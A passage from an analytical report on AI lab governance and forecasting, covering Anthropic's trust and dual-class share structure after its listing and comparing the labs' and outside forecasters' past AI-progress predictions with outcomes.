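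The copied policies also had real effects, since OpenAI's framework had committed it to the pause of August 2026. By then Anthropic, whose policy had come first, had dropped the unconditional version of its promise. Labs that had followed Anthropic in adopting a policy could easily follow it in weakening one, as GovAI feared, but it is too early to know whether they will.

### The trust and the stock market listing

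Anthropic's founders tried to protect their mission by giving outsiders power over the board. In 2023 the company created a share class, Class T, for a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. This avoids two weaknesses of OpenAI's foundation: most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and its wealth depends on the company's share price.

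The trust got its majority, but the listing in November 2026 added a second centre of power, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The table combines that account with Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which described the planned employee shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
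|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | At most 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees, under the September plan | Tie-breaking votes on some issues |

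If no majority of the seven founders agrees, their share is voted the same way as the public's shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the founders remaining. According to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, isn't in the group.

The structure protects the company well against outside shareholders, who, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. It is less clear how well it protects the mission from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, the threat came from investors. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors had a power of termination. Control has therefore shifted from investors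 towards the founders and employees. OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees may now have a formal way to do something similar.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Altman's idea in 2015 was that the people who decide whether to release an AI should gain nothing from its success. Anthropic applies something like this only to its trustees.

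The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and the fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably be good at noticing dishonesty or bad management, but might need a lot of help to judge whether a model is dangerous.

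Even a determined board would find it expensive to slow down. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing. Anthropic would owe most of that rent even if it stopped releasing models. No public record shows the trust's directors overruling the company's management, so the trust's main power, like that of OpenAI's safety committee, has not yet been tested in a serious conflict.

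### What five years can't settle

Amodei's central claim is that Anthropic makes AI less risky than it would be without the company. Checking this requires knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and whether they would have adopted safety frameworks anyway. Anthropic's acceleration of AI development is easier to measure than its reduction of risk, so the strategy may look worse than it is. Anthropic's own account of its influence is probably biased in the strategy's favor.

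Core Views also considered cases where alignment is easy, hard or practically impossible. If it was practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this, raise the alarm and help stop development. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he didn't specify what evidence would convince him. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, several years of mostly well-behaved models are weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

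## How far to trust the labs' forecasts now

The leaders of all three labs have forecast when AI far more capable than today's will arrive, and all the main dates fall before 2030. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the labs have also made shorter-term forecasts since 2024 whose dates have passed. These can be compared with the founders' older record.

OpenAI's best-known date comes from a livestream on 28 October 2025, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki set a goal of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second goal to mean an AI that handles whole research projects on its own. Fortune (2026) added that it could set its own research questions. But Altman and Pachocki also give a much weaker version in The Decoder's *OpenAI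 now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, where they expect that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI working in tandem with its staff.

Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, between October 2028 and October 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). In early 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

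Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By March 2025 Anthropic expected it in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei was more cautious, writing that it could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further off. Only the March 2025 forecast is definite enough to be proved clearly wrong, and its deadline is still a few months away.

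All of these men gain something if people believe them. OpenAI announced its research goals alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, and it needs investors to fund that plan. Anthropic's shareholders will presumably pay more for a company close to powerful AI. Hassabis no longer runs a business day to day, so his financial interest is weaker, but he wants to influence how the world handles AGI, and people are more likely to listen if he predicts it soon. A lab also has a reason to play down its progress, since admitting very fast progress invites regulation.

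### Forecasts that have come due

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". It was right that AI would make discoveries in 2026, but it greatly underestimated their significance. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed later that month, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

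The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These corrections hardly affect the score. Significant discoveries came at least 14 months before the start of 2028, a delay ratio of about 0.45. The ratio somewhat overstates how far progress outpaced OpenAI's expectations, because OpenAI had named a date by which it felt confident, which is later than the date it would have thought most likely. Still, OpenAI would not have written "very small" if it had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled within the year.

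On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met its "research intern" goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The published evidence mostly concerns shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. A human intern with that record would still be useful, so the goal probably counts as met, though OpenAI defined it, took the measurements and judged the result.

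Amodei's forecast about programming is harder to judge. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic later disclosed in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If September 2026 is taken as the date the forecast came true, the delay ratio is about 3. But the filing doesn't show when Anthropic first passed 90%, and Amodei said in October 2025 that it already had, which would make the ratio 1.2. Both ratios are based only on Anthropic's code, whereas Amodei's forecast was about code in general, and it would come true most easily at a company that builds a coding model and has every reason to use it.

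The labs have sometimes been too pessimistic about their own work. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thought progress had been surprisingly slow and promised big leaps, which have since come.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was the most detailed forecast of this period. It came from outside the labs, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, used to work at OpenAI. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It also makes many smaller numerical predictions.

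AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, mostly because nearly half of them concern compute. The worst category was how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a critic published on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this low score came mostly from revising their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and much less from slow growth.

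Their later forecasts changed a lot. They had pushed their dates back during 2025, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his date for an automated coder, an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the scenario. Under even their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, that had less than a 4% chance of happening.

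They now think that an AI good enough for a lab to prefer it to all its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. On most readings of OpenAI's milestone, this one is harder, yet they expect it before OpenAI's goal of March 2028. That goal is no longer at the bullish end of the range. But a forecast that can move by more than a year because of one report, with most of its key evidence secret, could move back just as quickly.

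### Two longer records

Individual forecasts are weak statistical evidence. Epoch AI analysed a larger sample, a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. The forecasting site AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so their outlook resembled that of the labs' leaders, though few probably had inside information. The table gives their median forecasts and, for those who supplied an 80% range, how often that range contained the actual result.

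| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
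| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Forecasters did well on benchmarks, where they could extrapolate from past results, but worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecasts started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct starting figure, combined with the threefold growth many of them expected, would have given only $19 billion. Growth has since sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the frontier companies' combined revenue growth at 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 he covered.

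The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in three areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later, so accuracy about the next year seems to reveal little about who is right on AGI.

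The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest record of this kind. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and then grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which gives a score of 57% if partial hits count as half. The forecasts made in 2025 had the second-worst score of any year, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, those about the AI industry scored 75%, research 63%, hardware 44% and investment 38%.

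Benaich's team attributes most of its misses to timing, and gives as an example its 2023 prediction that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The team says this came true later, though Epoch AI's cost estimates don't support that. Here too, the forecasters grade themselves, but they publish their reasons, so anyone can dispute the grades.

### Adjusting the March 2028 goal

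Suppose that OpenAI's automated researcher slips by as much as earlier forecasts did. The goal was 29 months away when Altman and Pachocki announced it. With a delay ratio $r$, the expected date is

$$\text{28 October 2025} + r \times 29 \text{ months}.$$

The table first uses the ratios for Sutskever's 2017 milestones, then those for recent forecasts. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5.

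| Earlier forecast | Delay ratio | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: convincing chatbots | 1.8 | March 2030 |
| 2017: winning programming contests | At least 2.7 | May 2032 or later |
| 2017: proving a long-standing theorem | 2.8 to 3.1 | August 2032 to May 2033 |
| 2017: solving robotics | At least 3.1 | May 2033 or later |
| 2025: significant discoveries | 0.45 | November 2026 |
| 2025: research intern | 0.9 | January 2028 |
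| 2025: AI 2027's measurable predictions | 1.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 2025: AI writing 90% of code | 1.2 to 3 | September 2028 to early 2033 |

The middle of the 2017 group is the second half of 2032, and the middle of the recent group is about four years earlier, in the summer or autumn of 2028. One of the recent ratios is already too optimistic for this purpose, because November 2026 has passed and OpenAI doesn't claim to have such a researcher.

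A reader could also measure from today, since OpenAI met its interim goal on time. About 16 months remain, and applying the same 2017 ratios to that period gives a date in the second half of 2030. This halves the gap, but it has the usual flaw of judging forecasters by their latest update.

The length of the forecast is one reason to lean towards the older record. Every recent result in the table covers about eighteen months or less, and so do the survey and the State of AI predictions. Sutskever's list covered three years. The researcher goal, set 29 months ahead, was closer in length to his list than to anything the labs have got right since. Nobody has a good recent record on forecasts that long, because not enough time has passed.

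Better data is a reason to trust OpenAI's forecasts more now. Sutskever had no measured trend for robots or theorems and guessed the one for chips, whereas OpenAI now tracks its agents' success rate over time. Between March and October 2026, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success for each group keep multiplying at the same rate, both figures will reach about 92% by March 2028.

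It is easy to read too much into that sum. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. More importantly, people chose all the tasks. By OpenAI's own count, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August. An automated researcher in the strong sense has to decide what is worth studying. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a similar weakness in a popular measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete. The trend is clear enough, but nobody knows what task length would mean the job had been automated, or whether any finite length would.

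Measured trends can also depend on who measures them. In November 2025 OpenAI thought the cost of a given level of AI was falling about 40-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated about 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). After 29 months, the costs implied by those two rates would differ by a factor of about 15.

The forecast's reliability also depends on how much of the outcome OpenAI controls. In the weak version of its goal, AI does a significant fraction of research in tandem with people. OpenAI could largely achieve this by management decision, handing more work to its agents whenever it judged them good enough. Anthropic already credits Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development, and OpenAI will almost certainly be able to announce success by March 2028. The strong version depends on whether a machine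 can choose good research questions, which OpenAI can't settle by decision, so the delay ratios properly apply only to that version.

OpenAI could also choose to go slower, and the founders were worse at predicting their own conduct than anything else except safety. Short restrictions probably wouldn't move the date much. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. An agreement among the labs to stop for a year could delay the date much more.

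The strong version looks more likely to come a few months to two years late than four or five years late, because the recent evidence is about the task in question, while Sutskever's ratios come from a time when the field had neither language models nor much money. But the 2017 record is a good reason to keep a fair amount of probability on the 2030s, probably more than the past year's evidence alone would suggest.

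### Sales talk or inside knowledge

The strongest reason to discount the labs' forecasts is that they rest partly on the impressions of people who build and sell the product. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about using its models. METR thought that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are generally too poor at judging such things. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster.

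By the autumn the self-reports looked more credible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled to estimate how much AI had sped up research labour. Part of progress comes from extra chips, which AI didn't supply, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments haven't sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimated a speedup of roughly ten times, close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff had informally reported. The agreement is encouraging but rough, since every step involves an assumption, and Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

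Outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The clearest evidence of faster progress came from models that Anthropic hadn't released, so people who looked only at released models could reasonably doubt that progress had sped up at all. Mowshowitz argues that insiders had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, and that nobody should have been surprised when an auditor saw it and agreed.

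METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on clearly defined tasks is still uncertain, because the 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8 and nobody ran a controlled experiment. Less well-defined research may have sped up less.

There is even some evidence that a lab's public figure was too low. In August Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well short of double.

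Lab insiders have an advantage in forecasting mainly because they see unreleased models and the results of current experiments, so their advantage should be greatest for the next few months and fade after that. In November 2025, OpenAI had all its private data and still expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026. It is reasonable to trust a lab more than an outsider about what its next model will do, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have much less of an advantage in forecasting 2028 or 2029, when their labs will be training models that nobody has designed yet.
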